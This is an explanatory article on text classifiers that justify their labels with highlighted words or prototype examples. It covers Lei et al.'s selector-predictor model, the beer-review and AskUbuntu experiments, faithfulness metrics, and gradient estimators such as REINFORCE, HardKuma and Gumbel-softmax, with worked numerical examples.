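# Text classifiers that justify their outputs with highlighted words or prototype examples

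## Two ways for a text classifier to show its reasons

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or a number of stars for a beer review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which ordinarily give a label without showing how they reached it. Some researchers have therefore designed classifiers that justify every label. One kind selects a few words from the text and computes the label from those words alone. Another kind compares the text with stored examples and shows the user the most similar ones.

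A network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word with an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of test data for classifiers that justify their labels, uses 300 numbers per word in some of its models. Training sets these numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Transformer networks such as BERT also adjust each word's embedding to the words around it, so "head" gets different lists in sentences about beer foam and headaches. They can also produce a single embedding for a whole sentence. The network calculates a label from the embeddings using a great many internal settings, which its developers have fitted to texts with known labels but which contain nothing a person would recognize as a reason.

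### Words taken from the text

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, start from a beer review whose writer gave five stars for look and four for smell. The review covers the writer's expectations, then the color and carbonation, and finally the aroma. Lei and colleagues want a classifier that predicts five stars for look to also pick out the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They use this phrase to illustrate what a model should do, not to report an experimental result. The phrase is a good justification because it is short and because a person who saw only those words would still guess a high rating for look, though they would have no idea about the smell.

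Researchers call such a selection of input words a rationale or a highlight. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a survey of 65 datasets of human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) report the argument that "highlight" is the better term because "rationale" suggests a humanlike intention behind the selection. Both terms remain in use.

Instead of extracting words from the input, a classifier can explain its label in new ones. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of two sentences labeled "contradiction", one about a race dog running on a track and one about the dog running around his yard. The written explanation is that people do not usually have a race track in their yard. That fact appears in neither sentence, so no highlight could contain it. Free text can express more than a highlight and usually reads better, but a highlight is easier to test. Anyone can run the classifier on the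 highlighted words alone, or on the text without them, and see whether the label changes.

Human highlights came first. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used them to make a classifier more accurate, not to explain its outputs to users. One of the three highlighted the phrases in 1,800 film reviews that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, between eight and nine per review on average. For each phrase, they made a copy of the review without it, which they called a contrast example. They then trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that here added up a weight for each word present, and required it to be more confident about the original review than about the copy by a set margin. At the largest training size they tried, accuracy on 200 other reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.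 Neural networks have since displaced this type of classifier, but contrast examples are still used to test explanations.

Highlighting reasons as well as marking a label took roughly twice as long as marking the label alone for three of the four annotators whose time Zaidan and colleagues measured. The annotators also sometimes disagreed. In four cases, two annotators highlighted some of the same words, one as evidence for a positive verdict and the other as evidence for a negative one. In one of the disputed sentences, the reviewer conceded a film's "numerous flaws" before praising it.

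Lei and colleagues trained their model on only reviews and ratings, without human highlights. A selector picks words from the review, and a predictor produces the rating from those words alone. A penalty keeps the selection short and in connected phrases. The researchers used human annotations only after training, to check which words the model picked.

### The beer reviews

That check needs unusual data, with a separate rating for each quality of a product and some record of which sentences concern which quality. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) had assembled such data in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, using BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating website. Their set holds 1,586,259 reviews of 66,051 beers. Each review has free text and five ratings, for look, smell, taste, feel and overall impression. Lei and colleagues converted the ratings from a 0-to-5-star scale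 to a 0-to-1 scale and trained their model to predict the number, so the "label" in their beer experiments is a point on that scale.

McAuley and colleagues first hired crowd workers to annotate the sentences, but the workers' labels matched the researchers' own for only about 30% of sentences, which was not significantly better than chance. They then recruited two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. These two independently labeled the same 1,000 reviews, and their agreement scored 0.93 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement. Lei and colleagues report 994 annotated reviews in the version they used as a test set.

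These annotations are coarser than the rationales they help to check. They show which sentences are about smell, for example, but not which words in those sentences support the rating. Lei and colleagues therefore count a selected word as correct if it appears anywhere in a sentence about the right aspect, so "the" and "enticing" count equally in such a sentence.

A bigger difficulty is that the ratings are correlated, because people who love a beer tend to rate it highly on everything. The correlation averages 63.5% across pairs of ratings and reaches 79.1% between taste and overall impression. A model can thus predict the rating for look fairly well from words about smell, and ordinary training does little to steer it toward words about look. To reduce this problem, Lei and colleagues fitted a simple formula for each aspect that predicts its rating from the other four, then kept the reviews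 where the formula did worst, which left between 80,000 and 90,000 per aspect. Even so, taste stayed more than 50% correlated with the overall rating, and they left it out of the experiments on rationales. Reviews selected this way are an easier setting than the website itself, where beers rated highly for smell are usually rated highly for look too. Wiegreffe and Marasović also excluded the dataset from their 2021 survey because it had been retracted.

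### Reasons added afterwards and reasons built in

A developer can add highlights to a working classifier without rebuilding it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that works on any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. LIME makes many copies of a text, each with some words removed at random, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results, with one weight per word, and gives more influence to copies closer to the original. The words with the largest weights form the explanation. This is a post hoc explanation, in which a second, simpler model approximates the classifier for texts close to the original.

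A model like that of Lei and colleagues, by contrast, selects the highlighted words first and passes only those to the predictor, so there is no need to estimate afterwards which words it used. Rudin (2018) argues more generally, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare, and that the remedy is to use models people can interpret in the first place.

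Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified by the same tests that apply to post hoc methods. Their precedent is attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes to a later step in many networks. Some researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation, until a series of papers in 2019 cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives the output. DeYoung and colleagues took the opposite view of models that either pass a word to the predictor or remove it entirely. They regarded such models as faithful by construction, since one knows which words the predictor received, and so reported no faithfulness scores for them. But the selector has seen the whole text and its choice can depend on any part of it, so knowing which words the predictor received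 only partly explains the output.

Sun (2026) writes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that highlights now typically come from post hoc techniques, which developers can apply without changing or retraining the model. She also describes a wider shift in research from highlights to written explanations and step-by-step reasoning.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly labeled 94% of the messages held out from training. LIME showed that its output for one message depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the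 training messages, and 99% of those were labeled "atheism". This explanation was implausible, since "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but it was faithful as far as LIME's approximation holds, and it exposed a fault that the 94% accuracy had concealed. Highlighting "God" or "church" would have been more plausible but would have left the fault undetected.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also point out that people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because they would need to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Comparing a model's highlights with human highlights therefore measures only plausibility,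 and the same is true of comparisons with the sentence annotations of the beer reviews.

Written reasons are more prone to this problem than highlights, because a fluent sentence can be convincing regardless of what produced the label. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a large language model that writes a plausible reason should be credited with producing reasons, which may be useful in itself, but not with explaining its decision.

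Researchers usually assess the faithfulness of highlights through two properties. Sufficiency is how well the rationale alone supports the model's output. Comprehensiveness is how much removing the rationale reduces the model's support for that output. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate the difference with a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to "waste any more words on it". The first phrase is sufficient for a negative label but not comprehensive, because the refusal still sounds negative without it. A highlight that covers both phrases is sufficient and comprehensive. Zaidan and colleagues had made their contrast examples by deleting the annotator's rationale, and DeYoung and colleagues adapted the idea by deleting the model's own rationale instead.

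Neither property guarantees that an informed reader will accept the result. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examines two extraction methods on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the classifier labels whether a violation took place. One of the methods searches directly for passages that are sufficient, comprehensive and as short as possible. The experts still disagreed with the techniques as explanations of case outcomes. Their disagreement doesn't show whether the methods misrepresent the classifier or the classifier reaches its labels in a way no lawyer would.

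### Reasons by resemblance

A text classifier can justify a label by highlighting words in the text or by showing a similar text, which is called case-based reasoning. For example, it might label a review negative because the review resembles another one that was negative. *Interactively Generating Explanations for Transformer-based Language Models* (Schramowski, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) applies case-based reasoning in Proto-Trex, a transformer network that labels a text by its similarity to a set of prototypes. The network learns each prototype as an embedding during training, and the user sees it as a piece of text, usually the nearest training example.

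Other papers cite this work as both "Schramowski et al. (2021)" and "Friedrich et al. (2022)". It is a single preprint with four versions, the first from 2 September 2021 and the last from 11 March 2022. The current version is *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, by Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021). The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence lists the 2021 text under the same preprint number, but with the title *Interactively Generating Explanations for Transformer Language Models* and Schramowski as first author. It lists the three-page conference version of 2022 with Friedrich first. An earlier version of the preprint marks the two as equal contributors, so the change of order doesn't affect credit.

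Schramowski and colleagues compare a post hoc explanation with prototype explanations for the same input text. LIME, the post hoc method, colors individual words according to whether they push the label towards positive or negative sentiment. The researchers argue that such coloring can leave a user with no idea why the network decided as it did. Proto-Trex instead displays an example that the text resembles, and a reader can read the whole example and judge whether the comparison is fair. However, a whole sentence does not show the reader in what way the two texts are alike. They might share a subject, a tone or some phrasing, and the network calculates similarity from embeddings, which need not match any resemblance a person would notice.

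## The selector and predictor of Lei et al. (2016)

Lei and colleagues used one neural network as the selector, which they call the generator, and another as the predictor, which they call the encoder. Some later researchers call the selector an extractor. The design is still in use. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, for example, Dai and Goebel (2026) train a small selector and predictor to learn from the highlights and labels of a more capable pair.

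### One review, from text to rating

In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, Lei (2017) illustrates the model with a review that gives a beer five stars for look and two for aroma. The beer "pours ridiculously clear with tons of carbonation", its foam settles slowly, and the reviewer calls it "a real good lookin' beer" before complaining about the smell and taste. Suppose the model has to predict the look rating, which is 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

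The selector reads the review with a recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time and updates a list of numbers summarizing what it has read so far. It reads the review once forwards and once backwards, so at each word it has one summary of the text up to that point and another of the text from that point on. It combines the two into a probability that the word belongs in the rationale. The same word can therefore get different probabilities in different places. For example, a selector trained on look should give "good" a high probability in a sentence about the beer's appearance and a low one in a sentence about its taste.

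The model then randomly draws a mask, a list with a one for each selected word and a zero for each of the others. A word with a probability of 0.9 is selected in about nine draws out of ten. For the words "this is a real good lookin' beer", the mask 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 selects the last five. One review can produce many different masks. In Lei's diagram, one candidate rationale has a probability of 0.8 and the other four have 0.1 or less.

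The predictor, also a recurrent network, reads the selected words and turns its final summary into a rating. If the mask leaves out the complaints about smell, the predictor does not receive them. Lei and colleagues describe its input as a shorter text made of the selected words. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) instead multiplies each word's embedding by its entry in the mask. This replaces the embeddings of unselected words with zeros but keeps the text at its original length, so the predictor could also learn from the positions of the selected words.

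### Independent and recurrent selection

Lei and colleagues tried two selectors. The independent selector computes a probability for every word and then makes a separate draw for each. The probability of a whole mask is the product of the probabilities of its entries:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x) × … × p(zₗ | x)

Here x is the text, z is the mask, z₁ is the mask's entry for the first word, and l is the number of words. The selector draws each entry independently, but each entry's probability depends on the whole text because the selector processes the text in both directions.

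Drawing each word separately causes trouble when a review contains two phrases and either one would be enough for the prediction. Suppose the selector gives a probability of 0.5 to every word in two five-word phrases. It will usually pick scattered words from both, and it will pick all five words of a particular phrase only once in 32 draws on average. It can avoid this by giving the words of one phrase probabilities near 1 and those of the other probabilities near 0, but it cannot represent "either phrase, but not both".

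The recurrent selector goes through the text from the beginning and takes its earlier draws into account:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(zₗ | x, z₁, …, zₗ₋₁)

An extra recurrent layer summarizes these draws in 30 numbers, so after selecting "real", the selector can raise the probability of "good" to nearly 1, and after selecting one complete phrase, it can lower the probability of every word in the other phrase. The extra layer increases the number of internal settings only from 323,000 to 358,000.

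### What a selection costs

To train the two networks, Lei and colleagues assign a cost to every mask the selector might draw:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches)

A switch is a place where a selected word is next to an unselected one. The squared error favors words that help the predictor estimate the rating accurately, the penalty per word favors short rationales, and the penalty per switch favors connected phrases. Without the two penalties, as Bastings and colleagues point out, the selector could select the entire review, and the model would become an ordinary text classifier.

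For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues tried values of 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004 for λ₁ and set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With the middle value, each selected word adds 0.0003 to the penalty and each switch adds 0.0006. Selecting the phrase "a real good lookin' beer" adds 0.0015 for its five words and 0.0012 for two switches, one at each end, for a total of 0.0027. Selecting five isolated words from the same review ("clear", "carbonation", "impressive", "dense" and "good") also adds 0.0015 for the words, but it adds 0.0060 for ten switches, one on each side of each word, for a total of 0.0075.

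These penalties are small, but so are the prediction errors. When Lei and colleagues trained a predictor on full reviews, without a selector, its mean squared error on test reviews was 0.0087, which corresponds to a typical miss of just under half a star. The penalty for five isolated words is almost as large as that error, and the penalty for five adjacent words is less than a third of it. Suppose that adding five words moves the predicted rating for this beer from 4.5 stars to 4.75. The squared error then falls by 0.0075, from 0.01 to 0.0025. That reduction is much larger than the penalty for five adjacent words but only slightly larger than the penalty for five isolated ones.

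The 0.0087 figure comes from a model that predicted all the ratings from 260,000 ordinary reviews. The penalties mattered less in the rationale experiments, because Lei and colleagues ran those on reviews selected to have ratings that were hard to predict from the beer's other ratings. Lei's thesis plots the total cost for smell on a scale from 0.03 to 0.06.

The penalty per switch also explains why rationales contain words such as "a" and "of". If the selector has chosen two words with one unselected word between them, adding the middle word increases the penalty by 0.0003 but removes two switches, which reduces it by 0.0012. Filling any gap shorter than four words lowers the total penalty, even if the words in it express no opinion. Some highlighted words may therefore not have contributed to the rating.

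This preference for connected phrases suits beer reviews better than some other texts. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) reports that human highlights for smell in the beer reviews average 18.4 words in 1.4 separate stretches, while those in a set of film reviews average 145.1 words in 9.0 stretches. With the penalties above, nine stretches inside a text would incur a penalty of 0.0108 for switches alone, so training on the film reviews would strongly push the selector to leave some of them out.

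Even without penalties, a selector gains little by collecting all the evidence. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, give the example of a diner who writes that the food is delicious and that they like it very much. Either statement is enough to identify the review as positive, so once the selector has picked one, adding the other hardly improves the prediction. A penalty on each additional word further discourages adding the second statement, so the resulting rationale is sufficient but not comprehensive.

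Liu, Deng and colleagues also use a newer and now common version of the length penalty, which penalizes the distance between the share of words selected and a target share, such as 10%, rather than each selected word. With the original penalty, a developer has to train the model to see how long its rationales are, then adjust λ₁ and train again. A target gives more direct control, but it pushes the selector towards the same share in every text, including texts where a single word would be enough.

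### An average over every possible mask

The cost above belongs to one mask, but the selector gives a probability to every possible mask. Lei and colleagues therefore minimize the expected cost, which is the average over all masks, weighted by their probabilities:

expected cost = Σ p(z | x) × cost(z, x, y), summed over every mask z

Here y is the true rating. Lei et al. train both networks to minimize the total expected cost over the training reviews. The predictor gets better at rating beers from the words it receives, while the selector shifts probability towards masks that have led to low costs. The selector learns which words to choose only from how its choices affect the cost.

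This sum has too many terms to calculate exactly for a text of ordinary length. Each word is either selected or not, so a text of l words has 2ˡ masks. The average review in the dataset has about 145 words, which gives about 4.5 × 10⁴³ masks.

At least with the independent selector, the expected penalties can be computed without going through every mask. The expected number of selected words is the sum of the words' probabilities, and the expected number of switches depends only on pairs of neighboring words. Bastings and colleagues use similar formulas in their version of the model. The expected squared error cannot be computed this way, because the predictor responds to combinations of words. Its rating for "not good" does not follow from its ratings for "not" and "good" separately, so an exact sum would require running it on every mask. Lei and colleagues instead draw a few masks for each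 review and use them to estimate how to adjust the networks. Dai and Goebel still describe the search through possible selections as computationally challenging.

### The beer experiment

Lei and colleagues trained separate models for look, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), each on one of the subsets in which they had weakened the correlation between the ratings. They chose the version of each model with the lowest loss on 10,000 development reviews, then compared the words it selected with the annotated sentences.

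They made the same comparison for two other methods. One was a neural network with attention, whose rationale was the words with the largest attention weights. The other was a support vector machine, from which they took the single words and word pairs with the largest learned weights. For look, the recurrent selector chose 14% of the words and every other method chose 13%. All methods chose 7% each for smell and palate. The table shows each method's precision, the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect.

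| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Independent selector | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the annotated reviews in which the relevant sentences make up 18.5% of the text for look, 15.6% for smell and 12.4% for palate. A method that picked words at random would have about that precision, so the support vector machine did little better than chance on smell.

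The recurrent selector beat the independent one by at most 1.5 percentage points. It generally learned faster, but both started training with low precision and ended with similar precision. Attention did much worse than either. Having to select too many words doesn't explain this, because Lei's thesis gives attention a precision of 89.1% for look even when it selects only 1% of the text. The recurrent selector also lost precision when it selected more words for look, falling from 96.3% with 14% of the words to 91.2% with 16%.

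Lei and colleagues also checked how much accuracy the model lost by discarding most of the text. They trained it on 220,000 reviews to predict all the ratings together, and varied the penalties to get rationales of different lengths. Its error with only a small share of the words was close to that of the predictor trained on full reviews.

Bastings and colleagues reimplemented the model and got almost the same precision, with 94.8% for look, 95.1% for smell and 80.5% for palate. Liu, Niu and colleagues trained a version with a different recurrent network and with positive and negative labels instead of numerical ratings. Its precision was 69.3%, 81.3% and 68.6% with about 10% of the words selected. They also quote results for a version built on BERT, a far more capable network, which reached only 48.7%, 44.2% and 25.1%. These versions differ from the original in several ways, so their scores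 don't refute the 2016 results, but they show that putting a newer network into the same design doesn't guarantee precision above 90%.

### What the precision measures

Precision measures how well the selector finds the part of a review about a given aspect, such as smell. This can be easy when the reviewer labels each part. One review that Lei and colleagues print has "a:" before the remarks on appearance and "s:" before those on smell. A selector that always took the words after "s:" would score very well on such reviews, whether or not those words expressed an opinion.

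Like any comparison with human annotations, precision tests plausibility, not faithfulness. A model might predict the rating for smell from a sentence about foam, because people who like a beer's foam tend to like its smell. If it highlights that sentence, it shows the user exactly what text the predictor received, yet its precision is zero. Another model's selector might classify the whole review as favorable and signal this to the predictor through its choice of otherwise uninformative words from the sentence about smell. That model's precision would be 100%, even though this is a case of degeneration.

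The test also doesn't measure what the selector leaves out. With 7% of the words selected and a precision of 95.1%, the rationales for smell cover less than half of the text in the relevant sentences. This is fine if a few words are enough for the prediction, but a user could miss a reservation later in the same sentence.

The annotated reviews are nearly all favorable. After Liu, Niu and colleagues converted the ratings into positive and negative labels, they had 923 positive and 13 negative annotated reviews for look, 848 and 29 for smell, and 785 and 20 for palate. High precision on these reviews is therefore almost no evidence of how well a model justifies a bad rating, which is often when a user most wants a justification.

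### Finding similar questions on AskUbuntu

Lei and colleagues ran another test that did not depend on annotated sentences. They used 167,000 questions from AskUbuntu, a website where many people ask technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system that others have already asked. Each question had a short title and a longer body, and users had marked 16,000 pairs as similar. The researchers trained the predictor to turn questions into embeddings so that similar questions got similar embeddings. The selector chose words from a question, and the model then ranked 20 candidate questions by their similarity to it.

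Lei et al. scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is higher when similar questions rank nearer the top and is unrelated to the precision of highlights. On the test questions, rankings based on full question bodies scored 53.0, and those based on titles alone scored 60.0. The recurrent selector scored 54.6 with 11.6% of the words and 55.6 with 32.8%. This tests sufficiency, since a rationale scores well only if the model can use it to find similar questions. Some rationales included error messages from the question body, which help identify the same problem in other questions but are usually missing from titles.

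Lei and colleagues describe the best result, 56.5, as close to that of the titles. The model and the titles both scored 56.5 on the development questions, but on the test questions the same model was more than four points behind. The gain over full bodies depended heavily on the settings. The researchers varied both penalties, and made the penalty per word dozens of times higher than for the beer reviews because the error was on a different scale. Of the 41 runs that Lei plots in his thesis, only 11 scored above 53.0 on the test questions, 8 of them with the recurrent selector. In most runs, therefore, the model would have ranked the candidates at least as well by reading the whole body.

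## Learning a yes-or-no choice of words

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly makes small changes to the network's internal settings to lower the loss. It needs to know how much the loss would change if each setting changed slightly, which is called the slope. Backpropagation calculates these slopes by working backwards from the loss through every step of the calculation. This requires each step to respond smoothly to small changes, but a choice between selecting a word and leaving it out does not.

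Backpropagation works as usual for the predictor of Lei and colleagues, because once the selector has drawn a mask, the predictor is an ordinary network with some words as its input. The selector is harder to train. Suppose it gives a word a probability of 0.3. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the word if the number is below 0.3. If the number is 0.5, the word stays out, and it would still stay out if the probability were 0.31. The predicted rating would be the same, so the slope is zero, which gives gradient descent no indication of whether to raise or lower the probability. The penalty for length has the same problem, because a count of selected words has a slope of zero almost everywhere, as De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*

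Multiplying the word's embedding by 0.3 instead of making the draw would let the loss change smoothly with the probability, but it would also let every word reach the predictor. The shrunken embedding still identifies the word, and the predictor could learn to scale it up again. The highlight would then no longer show which words the predictor had received. For this reason, De Cao and colleagues treat any mask value other than zero as a leak of information. FRESH, a later method, avoids the need for a slope by training the selector and predictor separately. Researchers who train them together have to estimate the slope another way or change the mask so that it has one.

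### Learning from sampled masks

Lei and colleagues used a form of REINFORCE, a method from 1992. It relies on the fact that the probability of a mask changes smoothly with the selector's settings, even though the mask itself does not. If θ is one of those settings, the slope of the expected cost is

∂/∂θ Σ p(z | x) × cost(z) = Σ cost(z) × ∂p(z | x)/∂θ

The cost of a particular mask does not depend on θ, so only its probability changes. This sum still runs over every possible mask. However, the slope of a logarithm is ∂log p/∂θ = (∂p/∂θ)/p, so p × ∂log p/∂θ can take the place of ∂p/∂θ:

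gradient = Σ p(z | x) × cost(z) × ∂log p(z | x)/∂θ

The right-hand side is now an average weighted by the masks' probabilities, so the program can estimate it by drawing a few masks. For each one, it multiplies the cost by the slope of the mask's log-probability, then averages the results.

An example with one word shows how noisy this is. Suppose the selector picks the word with probability 0.3, and the loss is 0.02 if it picks the word and 0.09 if it doesn't. The selector computes this probability by passing a number called a logit, which can take any value, through an S-shaped function whose output lies between 0 and 1. At a probability of 0.3, a small increase in the logit raises the probability by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 times as much. Since picking the word lowers the loss by 0.07, the true gradient with respect to the logit is −0.07 × 0.21 = −0.0147. The gradient is negative, so gradient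 descent should raise the logit and make the selector more likely to pick the word.

After each draw, REINFORCE has only the cost of the choice it drew, so it cannot compare the two costs. The last two columns show what happens when the program first subtracts a fixed number, called a baseline, from the cost.

| Draw | Chance | Cost | Slope of log-probability | Estimate | Estimate, baseline 0.069 | Estimate, baseline 0.041 |
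|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.7 | +0.0140 | −0.0343 | −0.0147 |
| Not selected | 0.7 | 0.09 | −0.3 | −0.0270 | −0.0063 | −0.0147 |
| Average | | | | −0.0147 | −0.0147 | −0.0147 |

Without a baseline, the estimates are right on average, but three draws in ten push the logit the wrong way. In those draws the selector makes the better choice, and training makes that choice less likely, because both costs are positive and REINFORCE therefore discourages whatever was just drawn. The word becomes more likely to be selected over time only because training discourages leaving it out more strongly than keeping it. A single estimate has a standard deviation of 0.019, which is larger than the gradient itself, and averaging about 160 draws would bring the typical error down to a tenth of the gradient.

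A baseline doesn't change the average estimate, because the slopes of the log-probability average to zero: 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. With the expected cost of 0.069 as the baseline, both estimates have the right sign and the standard deviation falls to 0.013. A baseline of 0.041 removes the noise completely, which is possible only because there is just one word. In a beer review, some 145 words share a single cost, so each word gets credit or blame for a result that depends mostly on the others. The variance of such estimates grows in proportion to the number of choices, according to *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016).

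Lei and colleagues mention that techniques of this kind could make training more stable. *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) later trained the model with and without a running average of past losses as the baseline, five times each on several datasets. It scored the labels by F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The baseline raised the average F1 from 0.76 to 0.78 on sentences from film reviews but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.56 on hotel reviews. Both versions also tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so the researchers had to impose a length on the rationales afterwards.

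### Draw, stretch and clip

Bastings and colleagues changed the mask instead. Each entry in their mask is a number that is often exactly 0, often exactly 1, and otherwise somewhere in between. They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1 and has two settings, a and b, that control its shape. For every word, the selector outputs an a and a b in place of a probability. The program then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes the mask's entry h in three steps:

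k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = l + (r − l) × k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The first step draws a value k from the distribution, the second stretches the range to slightly below 0 and slightly above 1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The researchers call the result HardKuma. In their example, a and b are both 0.5 and the stretched range runs from l = −0.1 to r = 1.1. A u of 0.1 gives k = 0.036 and t = −0.057, so h is 0 and the word is left out. A u of 0.9 gives t = 1.076, so h is 1 and the word is kept. A u of 0.5 gives h = 0.575, so the predictor receives the word's embedding scaled by 0.575.

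All the randomness is in u, which does not depend on the selector. For a given u, a small change in a or b moves h smoothly as long as h lies between 0 and 1, so backpropagation can pass through the mask into the selector. Researchers call this reparameterization. It gives the selector more information than REINFORCE does, because it measures how the loss responds to each word's mask entry, while REINFORCE gives every word the same overall loss.

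The chance of an exact 0 or 1 follows from the formula for the probability that k is at most some value, which is 1 − (1 − kᵃ)ᵇ. In the example, t is 0 or less when k is at most 0.1/1.2, or 0.083:

P(h = 0) = 1 − (1 − √0.083)^0.5 ≈ 0.157

It is 1 or more when k is at least 1.1/1.2, or 0.917:

P(h = 1) = (1 − √0.917)^0.5 ≈ 0.206

The other 64% of draws land in between. Only those draws pass a gradient from the prediction error back to the selector, because a clipped value stays the same when a or b changes slightly.

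After training, the model takes the most likely of an exact 0, an exact 1 and a value in between, instead of drawing at random. If a value in between is most likely, it uses the mean of the original distribution, which is 0.53 in the example. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a nonzero entry as selected, so a highlight can include words that reached the predictor at partial strength and doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Words outside the highlight have an entry of exactly 0.

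In 2019, HardKuma's precision on the beer reviews was 98.1% for look (with 13% of the words selected), 96.8% for smell (7%) and 89.8% for palate (7%). It beat the same researchers' version of the Lei model by only 1.7 percentage points for smell but by 9.3 for palate. The researchers also tested both models on single sentences from film reviews, with five possible labels from very negative to very positive. Using around 40% of the text, HardKuma labeled 45.8% of test sentences correctly and the Lei model, trained with REINFORCE, labeled 42.2% correctly. A classifier that read the full text averaged 47.4%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new mask, because the HardKuma models also used a different method to control the length of the selection.

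De Cao and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a classifier they had already trained on film-review sentences. For each sentence, they looked for the smallest set of words that preserved the classifier's output. They used only sentences of up to 25 words, far shorter than a beer review, so that an exhaustive search could find the best answer. A close relative of HardKuma that stretches and clips a different starting distribution found an optimal set for only 33% of the sentences. REINFORCE with a running-average baseline found one for 9%. The classifier stayed the same throughout, so the gap cannot be due to a predictor that was still learning.

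### Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through gradient

Most later select-then-predict models use a method that Jang and colleagues published for choices among any number of options. Liu, Deng and colleagues credit Bao et al. (2018) with bringing it to rationales. Each word has two options, "select" and "leave out". The program takes the logarithm of each option's probability and adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution. Choosing the option with the higher total is exactly equivalent to drawing an option at random according to the original probabilities, so a word with a 0.3 probability of being selected is selected three times in ten on average.

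Choosing the higher total is still an abrupt step. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth formula, in which g₁ and g₀ are the two noise values and τ is a setting called the temperature:

y = e^((log p + g₁)/τ) / (e^((log p + g₁)/τ) + e^((log(1 − p) + g₀)/τ))

Suppose p is 0.3 and the noise values are 1.5 for selecting the word and 0.2 for leaving it out. The totals are 0.30 and −0.16, so selecting the word has the higher total. y is only 0.52 at a temperature of 5, but rises to 0.61 at 1 and 0.99 at 0.1. A low temperature gives nearly binary masks but makes the gradients erratic, because the formula is very steep close to a tie and almost flat elsewhere. Developers commonly start with a high temperature and lower it during training, as Dai and Goebel do from 5 to 0.1.

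If y itself were the mask, the predictor would receive a fraction of every word during training. The straight-through version rounds y to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives the text, then calculates the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. Dai and Goebel use this version, so their predictor receives only whole words and zeros.

The drawback is bias, an error that averaging over more draws cannot remove. Take the earlier word, with a loss of 0.09 if it is out and 0.02 if it is in. Suppose that, as its strength rises from 0 to 1, the loss falls steeply at first and then levels off, with a slope of −0.14 at 0 and no slope at 1. The simplest straight-through estimate, which predates Gumbel-softmax, multiplies the slope at the drawn value by 0.21. That gives 0 when the selector picks the word and −0.0294 when it doesn't, for an average of −0.0206. The true gradient is −0.0147, so the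 estimate is 40% too large. It has the right sign here, but that isn't guaranteed, because the estimate depends on how the predictor would respond to a slightly stronger or weaker word, and the predictor never receives a word at partial strength.

Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, describe straight-through methods as biased but less noisy than REINFORCE. A recent correction, ReinMax, in effect averages the slopes at the two ends, which would give exactly −0.0147 in the example, but it is much noisier. On a generative model, Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the plain straight-through estimate. They propose two less noisy variants, which they tested on generative models but not on classifiers that select words.

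A less noisy gradient does not always produce a better classifier. In a five-run comparison by Guerreiro and Martins, a Gumbel-softmax version of the Lei model averaged a higher F1 than the REINFORCE version on hotel reviews (0.83 versus 0.66) but a lower one on news articles (0.78 versus 0.92).

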